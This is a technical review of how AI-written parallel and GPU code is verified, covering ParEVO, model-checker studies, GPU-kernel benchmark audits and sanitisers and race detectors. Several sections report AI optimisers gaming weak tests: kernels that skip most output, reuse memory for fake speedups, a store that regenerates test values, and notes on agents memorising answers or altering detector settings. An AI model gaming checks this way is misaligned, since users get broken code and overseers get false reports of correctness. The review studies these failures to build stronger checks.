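ParEVO also guards against races by having the model write less synchronisation code. Its C++ programs use ParlayLib, a library of ready-made parallel operations such as sorting, filtering and adding up a sequence. One training example builds a list of events from the rows of a table. The program first counts in parallel how many events each row will produce. A running total of those counts then gives each row its own starting position in the list, and a second parallel pass writes the events. No two rows write to the same position, as long as both passes select the same events.

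A breadth-first search built this way would not need a shared counter for its queue. Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that such operations lead to "structurally fewer data races". This is plausible, but races are still possible because the model also writes functions that the library runs in parallel, and two copies of such a function can write to the same variable.

The earlier pass rates and speedups for graph problems compare one model before and after training on ParlayLib. The table below adds compilation rates. Build@1 is the share of first attempts that compile, and Pass@1 is the share that also pass the tests.

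| Model | Build@1 | Pass@1 | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.42 | 21.76 |
| The same model after training | 0.97 | 0.76 | 13.67 |

Most of the trained model's improvement came from more of its programs compiling. If the share of compiled programs that passed had stayed at about 68%, the higher compilation rate alone would have raised Pass@1 from 0.42 to about 0.66. That share actually rose to about 78%. Yang and colleagues describe the model's code as significantly safer, but these figures don't measure data races directly.

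The lower speedup may not come from removing races either. In a shortest-path example, the original model's program claims each vertex with a compare-and-swap, as variant C does, and accesses the shared distances only atomically. The trained model's program avoids atomic operations, but it copies the whole graph first and then updates the distances one at a time, and it took about 27 times as long. The faster program used atomics correctly, so this example gives no reason to prefer the slower one.

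### Evolved Rust programs

ParEVO also improved Rust programs, though the results were mixed. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors and data races, except in code the programmer marks as `unsafe`.

The maximal independent set problem asks for a set of unconnected vertices that no further vertex can join. Yang and colleagues say that the human-written baseline for this problem had a data race. The program evolved for speed replaced the baseline's ordinary bytes with atomic ones and ran about four times as fast. It was slightly slower on 32 threads than on one, so the speedup did not come from better use of the processors.

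For maximal matching, which pairs up neighbouring vertices until no further pair is possible, the evolved program reads and writes a shared array through raw pointers. A read through a raw pointer is still an ordinary read, so this does not ensure that threads see each other's writes, although the paper says it does. Each step of the program's parallel loop has a part that reads the array and a part that writes to it. The accesses are free of data races only if the loop finishes all the reads in a batch before it starts any of the writes.

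The evolved program for minimum spanning forests, the lowest-weight sets of edges that keep each part of a graph connected, ran about 10% faster than the baseline. It omits the baseline's check that each index into a shared array is within bounds, and assumes that every edge refers to a vertex that exists. Tests on well-formed graphs will never violate that assumption, no matter how large the graphs are or how often the tests run. If a user supplies a damaged file in which an edge points to a missing vertex, the baseline's check would stop the program, while the evolved version could write outside the array.

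## Re-examining AI-written code that had passed its tests

Several research groups have applied stricter checks to AI-written code, usually code that had already passed an ordinary test. They report failure rates from a few percent to about two thirds, but these rates are not comparable because the groups counted different things as failures. Depending on the study, a program could fail by returning a wrong value, breaking on an untested array size, losing precision, giving a different result on each run, or calling a forbidden library. Few of the checks looked for data races.

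### Concurrent Java programs under a model checker

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, asked 23 language models to write concurrent Java programs. The 115 tasks were 43 problems from a standard textbook and 72 variations written by a Gemini model, which the researchers kept after checking by hand.

They compiled each program and ran it under Java Pathfinder, a model checker that works through the possible thread schedules instead of letting the operating system choose one. The tasks specified few threads and few loop iterations to keep the number of schedules manageable. The search stopped at a time limit or at ten times the depth a reference solution needed. A program passed only if the tool reported no error.

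Of the 2,645 first attempts, 829 passed, 1,279 did not compile, and 537 compiled but failed under the model checker. Most of the programs that did not compile came from smaller models. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, did best. It passed on 77% of its first attempts and solved 91% of the tasks within three attempts.

| Error | Programs |
|---|---|
| Uncaught exception | 214 |
| Model checker crashed or ran out of resources | 81 |
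| Data race | 77 |
| No main method to start the program | 74 |
| Deadlock | 68 |
| Only one thread | 23 |

Races and deadlocks account for 145 programs, about 11% of those that compiled. This share is approximate because the counts for individual models do not add up to the totals. They do add up for Claude Opus 4.1, which failed 37 tasks. Seven of its programs had a data race, five had a deadlock, and in 15 other cases the model checker itself failed. Huang and colleagues count these 15 as errors because the checker worked on the reference solutions, but some of the programs may be correct.

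None of the programs had to pass a test suite first, so these rates do not measure how often test-passing code has a race. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that the model checker had passed and found 106 of them correct, which they report as a precision of 92%. This figure indicates how far to trust a pass, but not how many correct programs the tool rejected.

None of the nine faults found was a data race or a deadlock. Four programs passed wrong values between threads, two ended their threads improperly, two never let their threads interact, and one had an incomplete class. In one program, each thread made its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. The threads therefore shared nothing and could not race, so the model checker had nothing to report. Catching such a fault requires a specification of what the program should do.

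Huang and colleagues also tried the parts of CodeBLEU, a common score for how closely a program resembles a reference solution, that compare syntax and data flow. Programs written by the model Zephyr scored higher than WizardCoder's (0.53 against 0.46), but only 3% of them passed, compared with 42% of WizardCoder's. Similarity is a poor measure of whether a concurrent program is correct. Deleting one lock barely changes the score but can introduce a race, and a correct program may synchronise in a completely different way from the reference.

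ParEVO's training programs did much better under ThreadSanitizer. Yang and colleagues found no genuine race among the reports they inspected. Those programs had already passed tests, most of which reused human-written test logic from 593 original programs. They also used ready-made parallel operations, whereas the *CONCUR* tasks require the model to manage threads and locks itself. ThreadSanitizer checks only the schedules that occur during a run, so it may have missed races that a model checker would find.

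### The usual test for GPU kernels

Most of the other audits concern GPU kernels, which are small programs that many threads of a graphics processor run at once. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for AI-written kernels, runs each kernel on five random inputs. All five have the same shape, meaning the same array dimensions. It compares the results with those of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and accepts the kernel if every output value satisfies this condition:

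```text
|output − reference| ≤ tolerance + tolerance × |reference|
```

At low precision the tolerance is 0.01, so if the correct values are much smaller than that, almost any small number will pass. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an array of zeros passes on 4 of the 60 problems they examined. One of these is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025.

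Two kernels in the researchers' own results passed the tests for this problem without solving it. One split each row into 384 chunks and applied softmax to each, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers thought it was their best result. The other appeared to be 283 times as fast as the baseline, but it wrote only 0.3% of its output. Checking that each row added up to 1 would have caught both.

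Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted mistakes typical of language models in nine kernels and added 15 correct ones as controls. Sarkar then ran every kernel on many shapes and compared the results with a high-precision calculation. This check caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 controls.

One of the planted bugs depends on the shape of the input. The kernel processes a softmax row in blocks of fixed size and pads the last block if the row doesn't fill it. The padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total once softmax exponentiates it. The faulty kernel pads with 0, so each padded place adds 1 to the total. A row of 256 entries needs no padding, so the kernel handles it correctly but fails on a row of 3. In one comparison, the bug appeared in none of ten tests on regular shapes and in six of ten on boundary shapes.

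The experiment is less convincing about bugs that affect every shape. One such bug omits a factor of one half, which doubles every output. Sarkar reports that a fixed-shape test accepted this kernel because the test's tolerance was too loose, but KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 would catch such an error on inputs of ordinary size. The perfect score also comes from only nine bugs. Even if they were a random sample of real bugs, the check might miss up to 28% of such bugs, at 95% confidence. None of the nine was a race, and because Sarkar planted them, they do not show how often models make these mistakes.

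### The audit behind the 39.5% figure

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 AI-written GPU kernels from a public collection released by a project called Dr. Kernel. They reported correctness failures in 39.5% of the kernels and a broader headline rate of 62.1%. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) cite the 39.5% figure in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, describing the kernels as ones that an optimisation system had accepted. The collection does not record whether a kernel was correct, so Shah and Shrestha took a recorded speedup as the sign that the project had accepted it. KernelBench's standard check accepts 94% of these kernels.

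They tested each kernel in ten ways. A kernel can fail several of the tests below, and each percentage excludes kernels to which the test did not apply.

| What the kernel got wrong | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turned an invalid or infinite value into an ordinary number | 868 | 34.2% |
| Wrong values on varied or extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Failed at a new shape | 420 | 18.1% |
| Kept running totals at low precision | 352 | 13.8% |
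| Too much rounding error in reordered sums | 351 | 13.7% |
| Failed at some number precisions | 287 | 11.3% |
| Handled extremely small numbers differently from the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| Failed on inputs that expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Gave different output on identical runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Left its output on the wrong device | 45 | 1.8% |

Of the kernels, 62.1% had at least one violation, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) would fail at any tolerance. These 1,043 kernels hid an invalid or infinite value, gave different output on identical runs, overwrote an earlier result, crashed, or did not run at all.

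Of those 1,043 kernels, 868 hid an invalid or infinite value. An invalid calculation such as 0/0 produces NaN ("not a number"), which PyTorch usually passes on, so the user can see that something has gone wrong. Without this test, the 39.5% drops to 8.7% and the 62.1% drops to 42.9%.

Ye and colleagues cite the 39.5% while explaining how optimisers exploit weak tests, but the audit does not show that exploitation caused these failures. Ordinary programming habits can also cause them. For example, a loop that finds the largest number with `if (x > m) m = x` skips a NaN, because `x > m` is false when `x` is NaN.

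The failures most closely related to concurrency are the 126 kernels whose output varied across five identical runs. A data race can cause this, but so can threads that atomically add floating-point numbers in a different order, since the order affects the rounding. A race that leaves the output unchanged, or changes it in fewer than one run in a hundred, would usually pass this check. The audit did not test for races or out-of-bounds accesses, so it does not show how common they are.

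Shah and Shrestha also examined 213 kernels marked as correct in an archive from the company Sakana AI. All 213 failed at first, mainly because their design supports only one number precision. Without the precision tests, 43 (20.2%) still failed. Of these, 37 failed at a new shape, nine handled extremely small numbers differently from the reference, and four gave varying output; some kernels failed in more than one way. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs at the original shape.

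### KernelAudit and forbidden library calls

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the tests themselves. They collected 716 kernels, including some they had built to break the rules, and ran them through versions of six existing test systems. They then judged whether each kernel produced correct output, did the main computation itself, and had its running time measured honestly. They reached a verdict on 569 and left 147 undecided.

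Between 51.7% and 66.9% of the kernels that a test system had accepted failed the audit, depending on the system and excluding kernels for which the audit was inconclusive. The systems also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

Most of these failures were forbidden library calls. The audit found 313 kernels that made such calls, 118 that gave wrong results, and none with a falsified running time. To detect a forbidden call, Li and colleagues usually replaced the library's result with random noise. If the kernel's final output changed, the kernel depended on the library.

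One of the faults found in the audit was in a kernel called `exp_sqrt`, which gave the right answer on its first run and wrong answers on the second and third. Any test that runs a kernel only once would miss this fault. The audit did not include a specific check for data races.

### How an optimiser exploits a weak test

An optimiser can exploit a test without understanding it, because selecting for speed favours programs that skip work when the test cannot detect the omission. One kernel in Shah and Shrestha's audit returned its result in the same block of memory on every call. This gave it a recorded speedup of about four times, but each call overwrote the previous result, even if the caller still needed it.

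*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) presents Jitskit, which uses language models to write whole key-value stores (databases that save a value under a key and return it on request). Ye and colleagues report that one store seemed to become six times as fast, but the gain came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

A program can pass a test without storing the values it receives if the test creates them by a rule that the program can reproduce. The program then recomputes each value when the test reads it back. Every answer in the test is right, but a real user's data would be lost. Repeating the test would not expose the trick, so a tester would need to use values that the program cannot predict.

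An optimiser can skip synchronisation in parallel code in the same way. For example, it can drop the compare-and-swap from the breadth-first search, which leaves variant A.

Ye and colleagues point out that an agent that can see the test inputs may store the right answers to them. Hiding the inputs prevents this but does not otherwise strengthen a weak test. Agarwal and colleagues found their two false softmax results in ordinary model output, without any training or search that rewarded passing the test.

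### Methods that promise better code

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods meant to make AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one the method targeted. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information about correctness, and in about a quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

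Kadam also found that methods that optimise a single automated score tend to exploit it. Some of the fixes passed a code analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some models trained by reinforcement learning ended up writing trivial code.

In one of the review's new experiments, Kadam compared 66 methods on the same model with best-of-n, a simple alternative that generates several programs and keeps the one with the highest score. Only one method beat best-of-n on that method's main goal by more than the statistical uncertainty, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse. Much of the improvement reported for such methods over a single attempt may therefore come from the extra attempts.

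In another experiment with best-of-n selection, correctness on hidden tests fell for two of the four models as the number of candidates rose, because the score used to choose the winner did not fully measure correctness. An agent that chooses the fastest parallel program from many candidates runs the same risk.

An analyser feedback loop lowered the pass rate on one older benchmark by up to 9.94 percentage points, but none of the methods clearly changed correctness on programming contests held after the models' training. The review does not cover reliability, so it provides no direct evidence about data races. An agent that asks a model to "write safer code" would still need to check for them separately.

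### Duties nobody asked for

One strong objection to these audits is that they fail kernels for breaking rules that nobody gave the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that banning library use for the central computation was their own policy, and that the original prompts for their two main collections did not ban all such use. In one case, a hand-written kernel passed every output test but spent 99.6% of its time in library code. The audit failed it, but both human reviewers considered it acceptable because the library call was openly declared.

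The table shows how much each rate depends on one disputed duty. The last entry in the Sakana row is a range because some kernels failed several tests, and the published counts don't show which ones. The KernelAudit row covers the two main collections, and its last entry is the share of accepted kernels with wrong output.

| Audit | Failure rate | Disputed duty | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
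| Shah and Shrestha, Dr. Kernel | 39.5% | Pass on invalid and infinite values | 8.7% |
| Shah and Shrestha, Sakana | 20.2% | Work at shapes nobody tested | 4.2–5.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 56.1–70.8% | Do the main work without a library | 4.0–10.1% |

Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is presented as a replacement for a particular PyTorch operation, so it should do whatever that operation does, including passing on a NaN. This is a good argument for a kernel in a general library, where a hidden NaN can conceal a failed training run, but it matters less to a user whose data never contains one. Whether a kernel should handle other shapes depends on the task. A kernel requested for one fixed shape is not at fault if it fails at another, and Li and colleagues do not mark a kernel as incorrect for this alone.

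They also defend their thresholds. Seven kernels they wrote themselves passed every applicable test, and their copy of KernelBench's check agreed with the original in 98.5% of the cases they compared. These results make it less likely that faulty measurements caused the high failure rate, but don't settle what a kernel should be required to do. When they traced 31 disputed kernels by hand, they judged 16 to be plainly broken and 8 to be wrong depending on the tolerance. They discarded the other 7 as out of scope.

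Human review also narrows KernelAudit's result but does not overturn it. Reviewers who allowed openly declared library calls still rejected an estimated 44.2% to 51.6% of the accepted kernels in the two main collections. Many of those rejections were for undeclared library calls, which matter much less to someone who only needs a correct result than to someone who wants to know whether the model wrote a fast kernel.

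A stricter audit also leaves more tasks without a kernel. When Li and colleagues tried using their audit to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks, it selected only 62. Human reviewers found one of these unacceptable, and another was not reviewed. The existing test systems offered kernels for between 40.1% and 90.5% of the tasks, but reviewers rejected 15.1% to 40.5% of those kernels. The audit avoided most bad kernels partly by offering none for the other 170 tasks.

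The objection is much weaker for data races and out-of-bounds accesses. Both make the behaviour of a C or C++ program undefined, so code must avoid them even if the programmer didn't ask for that. The audit still has to state which inputs are valid, because an access may be out of bounds only for an array size that no caller will use.

*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) checks for exactly these faults. A language model writes down each kernel's assumptions, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the kernel is safe under them. Across 740 cases containing 1,370 production-grade kernels, the system reported possible bugs in 78.6% of the cases and proved 11.4% safe. A verifier may also report a kernel that is safe but hard to prove safe, so the 78.6% is not a bug rate.

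They then put the verifier inside an optimisation loop. All 77 optimisation runs ended with a verified kernel, and these kernels kept 99% of the average speedup that the optimiser achieved when verification was not required. Graph code may lose more speed, because where its threads collide depends on the input.

Ordinary testing would not have given the same assurance. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) reports that a read outside an array in a graphics processor's shared memory may neither crash the program nor trigger a report from NVIDIA's own checking tool. It also describes an AI-optimised kernel with more than 100,000 synchronisation steps, which replaced a simple version that had none. These steps are meant to keep threads from using data too early, and a test that compares outputs may not reveal that one is missing.

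## Sanitisers and race detectors that watch a run

A sanitiser can detect an error even when the program's output is correct. The compiler adds instructions that check memory accesses while the program runs, and the program reports an error when a check fails. Programmers can reuse their existing tests, but a sanitiser checks only what happens during those tests, so the errors it finds depend on the tests' inputs and, for parallel code, their schedules.

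### How AddressSanitizer checks an access

*AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool of the same name, usually called ASan, that finds out-of-bounds accesses and uses of memory after it has been freed in C and C++ programs. It sets aside *shadow memory*, in which each byte describes eight bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first *k*, and a negative value means it may use none of them.

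Before each access of one, two or four bytes, the program looks up the shadow byte and makes a short comparison:

```c
k = shadow[address / 8];
if (k != 0 && (address % 8) + size > k)
    report_error();
```

ASan also replaces the functions that allocate and free memory. Its allocator surrounds each block with padding, called *red zones*, so a write just past the end of an array lands in memory that the shadow marks as forbidden. The compiler adds similar padding around global variables and around arrays on a thread's stack.

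For example, the queue in variant A of the breadth-first search has 1,003 slots. If each slot takes four bytes, the queue takes 4,012 bytes, which fill 501 groups of eight bytes and the first four bytes of another, so the last shadow byte holds 4. A write to the last slot starts at position 0 of its group, and ASan allows it because 0 + 4 is not greater than 4. A write to a 1,004th slot would start at position 4, and ASan would stop the program because 4 + 4 is greater than 4.

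Duplicate vertices fill the slots in order, so the first entry past the end always lands in the red zone. ASan will catch any overflow of this queue that happens during a test, even if every distance is still correct. But the queue overflows only when there are at least four duplicates in the same level, so ASan will miss the bug if the threads never collide that often during testing.

To catch a use after free, ASan marks the whole freed block as forbidden and puts it in a *quarantine*, a queue of blocks that the allocator will not reuse for some time. If the program then follows a pointer to the block, the access fails the check. Without the quarantine, the allocator might already have given the memory to another part of the program, and the access would look valid.

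### Errors that AddressSanitizer misses

ASan's overhead is low enough to run it on most tests. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% on a standard set of C and C++ benchmarks, with memory use 3.4 times as high. They turned off the quarantine and the recording of call stacks for the speed measurements, so ordinary use may be slower. LLVM's documentation page *AddressSanitizer* gives a typical slowdown of 2 times. By 2012 the tool had found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

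ASan also has almost no false positives, but it misses some errors. Its red zones are between 16 and 2,048 bytes per block, according to slides by Vyukov (2013), one of the tool's creators, so even the largest covers only 512 four-byte entries. Suppose a C++ graph program leaves out its bounds check, as ParEVO's evolved Rust program for spanning forests did, and then reads a damaged file. ASan will catch the access if an edge points to a vertex just past the end of an array, but if the vertex number is too large by several thousand, the access may land inside another array, and ASan will miss it.

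If a program requests one large block and divides it into arrays itself, ASan puts no red zones between those arrays, so it does not detect an overflow from one into the next.

The quarantine also has limits. Vyukov gives its size as 256 MB, and the ASan settings shown in Felicijan's *Using Address Sanitizer with clang* still have the same figure. A graph program may free more than that at once, so an old block can soon be reused. The quarantine can't help when a program overwrites memory without freeing it. If VieCut did this when merging graphs in place, ASan would not report an access through an old pointer.

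ASan also doesn't check for data races. If one thread frees a block while another is using it, ASan may report a use-after-free, but Serebryany and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed. The report appears only if the free happens to come before the access.

### Uninitialised values, other undefined behaviour and Miri

ASan checks whether the program may use a piece of memory, but not whether anything has been stored there. MemorySanitizer (MSan) tracks values the program has never set and reports an error when one affects the run, for example in a condition or as an address. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* lists a typical slowdown of 3 times and memory use of 2 times. An option that traces where the bad value came from slows the program by a further 1.5 to 2 times. Every library the program uses needs instrumentation, because MSan doesn't track values stored by uninstrumented code and may wrongly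 report them as uninitialised.

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) detects other faults, such as signed integer overflow and the use of null or misaligned pointers. Most of its checks are simple comparisons that add little overhead. It can help with graph code, where a signed 32-bit edge count overflows at about 2.1 billion edges, but it only reports the overflow if a test uses a graph of that size.

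Miri is a similar tool for Rust. It interprets a simplified form of the program produced by the Rust compiler and checks every step for undefined behaviour. It detects memory errors, uses of uninitialised values, data races, and violations of Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same data. Because Miri tracks which block each pointer came from, it can catch an access that jumps over a gap into another live array, which ASan would miss.

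Miri interprets code, which is much slower than running compiled code, so programmers usually give it small tests. It also can't execute most calls to libraries written in C. Like the sanitisers, it checks one run at a time, although a programmer can change its random seed to get a different schedule. ParEVO's evolved matching program shares an array through raw pointers, and running it in Miri on a small graph could show whether the reads and writes in a batch race with each other. Miri would find the unchecked access in the spanning-forest program only if the test included an edge to a missing vertex.

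### Looking for races through locks

A race detector has to determine whether two accesses could have happened at the same time, even if they didn't in the observed run. Eraser, which Stefan Savage and colleagues presented in 1997, does this by tracking locks. It assumes that some lock should protect each shared variable and tries to identify it. For each variable, it starts with the set of all locks and, at every access, removes those the current thread does not hold. If the set becomes empty, no single lock protected every access, and Eraser reports a possible race. It reports nothing as long as a variable has been used by only one thread or only read by several.

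This method is not very sensitive to timing. Eraser can detect that two threads use different locks for the same variable even if they access it several seconds apart.

However, programs can order their accesses without locks. In variant C of the search, one thread writes a vertex into the queue, and another reads it after the barrier. A later level then writes new entries to the same memory. The barriers order these accesses, but no lock protects them, so Eraser would report a race in a correct program. Most level-by-level graph searches have this pattern.

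### Vector clocks

Modern detectors usually follow the happens-before order instead. *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard method, which gives each thread a *vector clock*, a list of numbers with one for each thread. A thread increases its own number when it synchronises, which divides its work into numbered periods. The other numbers record how much of each other thread's work must have happened before the thread's current point.

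In the rules below, `s` is anything threads use to synchronise, such as a lock or an atomic variable, and `max` takes the larger number in each position.

```text
t acquires s:  clock(t) = max(clock(t), clock(s))
t releases s:  clock(s) = max(clock(s), clock(t))
               then t adds 1 to its own number
t reads x:     report a race if clock(t) doesn't cover an earlier write of x
t writes x:    report a race if clock(t) doesn't cover an earlier read or write of x
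```

Suppose two threads running variant A have just passed a barrier. Thread 1's clock is `[5, 4]`, so it is in its own period 5, and anything it does now comes after everything thread 2 did up to period 4. Thread 2's clock is `[4, 5]`. Both threads are about to check the same vertex `v`.

Thread 1 reads 0 from `visited[v]` and writes 1, which the detector records as a write by thread 1 in period 5. Thread 2 then reads the same flag. Thread 2's clock covers thread 1 only up to period 4, so the detector reports a data race.

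In this run, thread 2 read the 1, `v` entered the queue once, and every distance was correct. The race report is still right, because nothing made thread 2 wait for thread 1's write, so thread 2 could have read 0 on another run.

### How an accidental order hides the race

Now suppose thread 2 is slightly slower. After claiming `v`, thread 1 calls `atomic_fetch_add` to take a slot in the queue. By default, this operation also synchronises the threads that use it, as if each acquired and then released the counter. The detector therefore stores thread 1's clock, `[5, 4]`, with the counter and moves thread 1 on to period 6.

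Thread 2 has meanwhile claimed a different vertex and takes the next slot. It combines its own clock with the counter's:

```text
max([4, 5], [5, 4]) = [5, 5]
```

It then moves on to its own period 6, which makes its clock `[5, 6]`. When it reads `visited[v]`, its clock covers thread 1's work up to period 5, including the write to the flag, so the detector reports no race.

The detector is correct about this run, because the two accesses were ordered, but only because thread 2 happened to take a slot for another vertex in between. The table compares these two runs with one in which the threads collide, assuming that the compiler translates the code literally and the queue has room.

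| What happens to `v` | Detector | Distances | Entries for `v` in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread 2 reads the flag soon after thread 1 sets it | Reports a race | Correct | 1 |
| Both threads read 0 before either writes | Reports a race | Correct | 2 |
| Thread 2 takes a slot after thread 1 does, then reads the flag | Silent | Correct | 1 |

An optimising agent might well replace the shared counter with a separate queue for each thread, because the counter slows the threads down. That would also remove the accidental ordering, so the detector could report the race for the first time, even though the faulty code was there before the change.

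Even so, a race detector is far more likely than an output test to expose variant A. An output test can fail only if the threads collide, which happens in about 1 run in 100,000 by the earlier estimate. If the threads had separate queues and did not synchronise during the level, an ideal detector would report the race on every run in which both checked the vertex, even if they did not collide.

### FastTrack and ThreadSanitizer's short memory

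Vector clocks take a lot of memory and time because the detector may have to store one number per thread for each memory location. With 64 threads, it might compare 64 pairs of numbers on a single memory access.

FastTrack, which Cormac Flanagan and Stephen Freund published in 2009, avoids most of this work. As long as the detector has found no race on a location, all the writes to it are ordered one after another. If a thread's clock covers the latest write, it also covers the earlier ones, so FastTrack stores only the latest write, as a thread and a period. In the first run above, it would store "thread 1, period 5" and compare that 5 with the 4 in thread 2's clock. When several threads read a location without any order between them, FastTrack goes back to a full list for the reads.

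ThreadSanitizer (TSan) uses the same shortened form but limits how many records it keeps. Paznikov, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection* that it keeps four for each aligned group of eight bytes. When all four are in use, a new record replaces one of them more or less at random. TSan can therefore miss a race even when both accesses occur in the run and it checks both.

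This limit may affect variant A in particular. Its flags take one byte each, so eight consecutive vertices share the same four records. If many threads check those vertices, their reads can replace the record of an earlier write. After ten random replacements, that record has about a 6% chance of remaining. Threads check vertices with many neighbours most often, so these vertices can cause both the most races and the most lost records.

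### What a clean run establishes

An ideal happens-before detector guarantees that if the run it watches contains a data race, it will report one, and that if it reports a race, the program has one. Al Thokair and colleagues note that the second guarantee strictly holds only up to the first report, since that race may have affected what happened afterwards. Papers on race detection often call a detector "sound" if it gives no false alarms, whereas a sound verifier misses no errors.

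Some detectors also predict races by working out whether the events of one run could have occurred in another order that contains a race. This can reveal races that the observed order happened to hide. But because the prediction starts from one run, it can't cover branches the program didn't take or graphs the program wasn't given as input.

A clean result therefore means that the detector found no race in the observed runs, or in other runs it could predict from them. It does not prove that the program is free of data races on every input. TSan can miss races even in a run it observes, because of its four-record limit.

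TSan's results also depend on the compiler. TSan adds its checks after most optimisations, so it monitors only the accesses that remain in the compiled program. If the compiler has removed a racy read, TSan can't check it, even though another compiler might keep it.

TSan's settings can also produce a clean result while the faulty code stays the same. According to LLVM, a programmer can exclude a function from checking, list known races to ignore, or turn off reports of races between atomic and ordinary accesses. The last option would hide races involving the ordinary first read that programmers often add to variant C. An agent that gets credit for clean runs should have no more control over these settings than over the benchmark.

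### OpenMP and false alarms

A happens-before detector avoids false alarms only if it tracks all the synchronisation. With OpenMP, a widely used system in which the programmer marks a loop as parallel and a library manages the threads, it often can't. The library usually comes already compiled, without TSan's checks, so TSan can't detect how the barriers inside it order the threads and can report races that don't exist.

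If variant C used OpenMP in this way, TSan could report a race every time one thread read a queue entry that another had written in the previous level. A reviewer who receives hundreds of these false reports may start to ignore all reports, including a real one.

Archer, a tool that Simone Atzeni and colleagues presented in 2016, solves much of this problem by reporting to TSan when OpenMP threads start, finish and meet at a barrier, so that TSan can include these events in its happens-before order. The original version also used static analysis to find loops that could not race, which TSan could then skip. LLVM now ships Archer with its OpenMP library, but OpenMP libraries that don't report these events will still cause false alarms.

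TSan's failure to detect some synchronisation could also explain why Yang and colleagues found no genuine race among the TSan reports they inspected for ParEVO, though this is hard to confirm without the individual reports.

### The cost of running several tools

The table gives the typical costs in LLVM's documentation, except for ASan's memory use, which comes from Vyukov's slides.

| Tool | Main errors it finds | Running time | Memory |
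|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Out-of-bounds accesses, use after free | 2 times | 2–3 times |
| MemorySanitizer | Use of uninitialised values | 3 times | 2 times |
| ThreadSanitizer | Data races | 5–15 times | 5–10 times |

Programmers can't run these three tools together. Conan's *C, C++ Compiler Sanitizers* lists them as mutually exclusive, and the compiler Clang rejects the combinations with an error message. In the mailing-list discussion *Using Multiple Sanitizers on one program*, Potapenko (2016) explains that their slowdowns would add up and that ASan's red zones would increase memory use, which the other tools would then multiply. Programmers can use UBSan and ASan in the same build.

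Running all the checks therefore requires building the program several times. Tests that normally take an hour would take roughly 10 to 20 hours under the three tools in turn. Timing also differs between builds, and when TSan finds a race, ASan cannot show the resulting memory error in the same run.

Memory can be a harder limit than time for graph programs. The original VieCut's 200 GiB queue could need 1 to 2 TiB under TSan. Testers can use smaller graphs, but these may never trigger the code that handles large ones.

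The slowdown also varies a lot between programs. Paznikov and colleagues measured an average of 2.8 times for the video tool FFmpeg and about 10 times for the database MySQL.

### Race detection at Uber

*A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (Milind Chabbi and Murali Krishna Ramanathan, 2022) describes how Uber applied Go's built-in race detector, which is based on TSan, to 46 million lines of Go code that ran about 2,100 services. Over six months, Uber found more than 2,000 data races, and 210 developers fixed more than 1,000 of them in 790 code changes.

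These programs already had tests, so the counts show how many races can remain in working commercial code. The counts exclude any races the detector missed, and they don't indicate how many of the races it found had harmed users.

Uber regularly ran its tests with the detector on the shared code and sent each report to a developer who could fix it. It did not require each change to pass the detector before accepting it, because the detector was too slow and its results varied from run to run. A change that introduced a race could pass, and the detector might then report that race while testing somebody else's change.

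An agent that tries dozens of changes in a row can blame the wrong one for a failure. ThreadSanitizer (TSan) reports the two conflicting lines of code, so the agent should check those lines before deciding what to revert.

### Cheaper race detection

Paznikov and colleagues reduce TSan's overhead by leaving out checks that can't affect whether it finds a race. The compiler adds no checks for data that stays within one thread, variables that the same lock always protects, or accesses that happen before any other thread starts. It also omits some repeated checks of the same location if no synchronisation comes between them. TSan still reports a race at such a location, but may point to a neighbouring line.

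These changes removed up to 91% of the calls to TSan's checking code. On average, the Memcached server ran up to 1.91 times as fast as under the original TSan, while MySQL gained only about 10%. Memcached was still about 4.5 times slower than normal, down from 8.5 times. The researchers ran both versions at least ten times on four of the programs. On three, the new version found every race that the original had reported in at least four runs. On the fourth, Chromium, it found all three races that the original reported.

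Graph programs may gain less. Their edge lists never change during a search, so in principle TSan need not check reads of them. But the analysis that recognises such data works on global variables, and graph programs usually allocate their arrays at run time. Irregular algorithms use shared allocated memory and addresses that depend on run-time values, and Paznikov and colleagues list both among the patterns their analysis handles poorly.

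Al Thokair and colleagues' detector examines only a few short, randomly chosen stretches of a run, which takes much less work but means it will miss some races. The number of events it examines depends on the number of threads, how many locks they hold at once and how certain the user wants to be, but not on the length of the run.

The detector's guarantee depends on how racy the run is. If at least a share ε of the run's events would have to change to remove every race, the detector reports a race with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The average run had 297 million events, so the 90% guarantee would apply only if about 3 million of them had to change. A program with one rare race falls far below that threshold.

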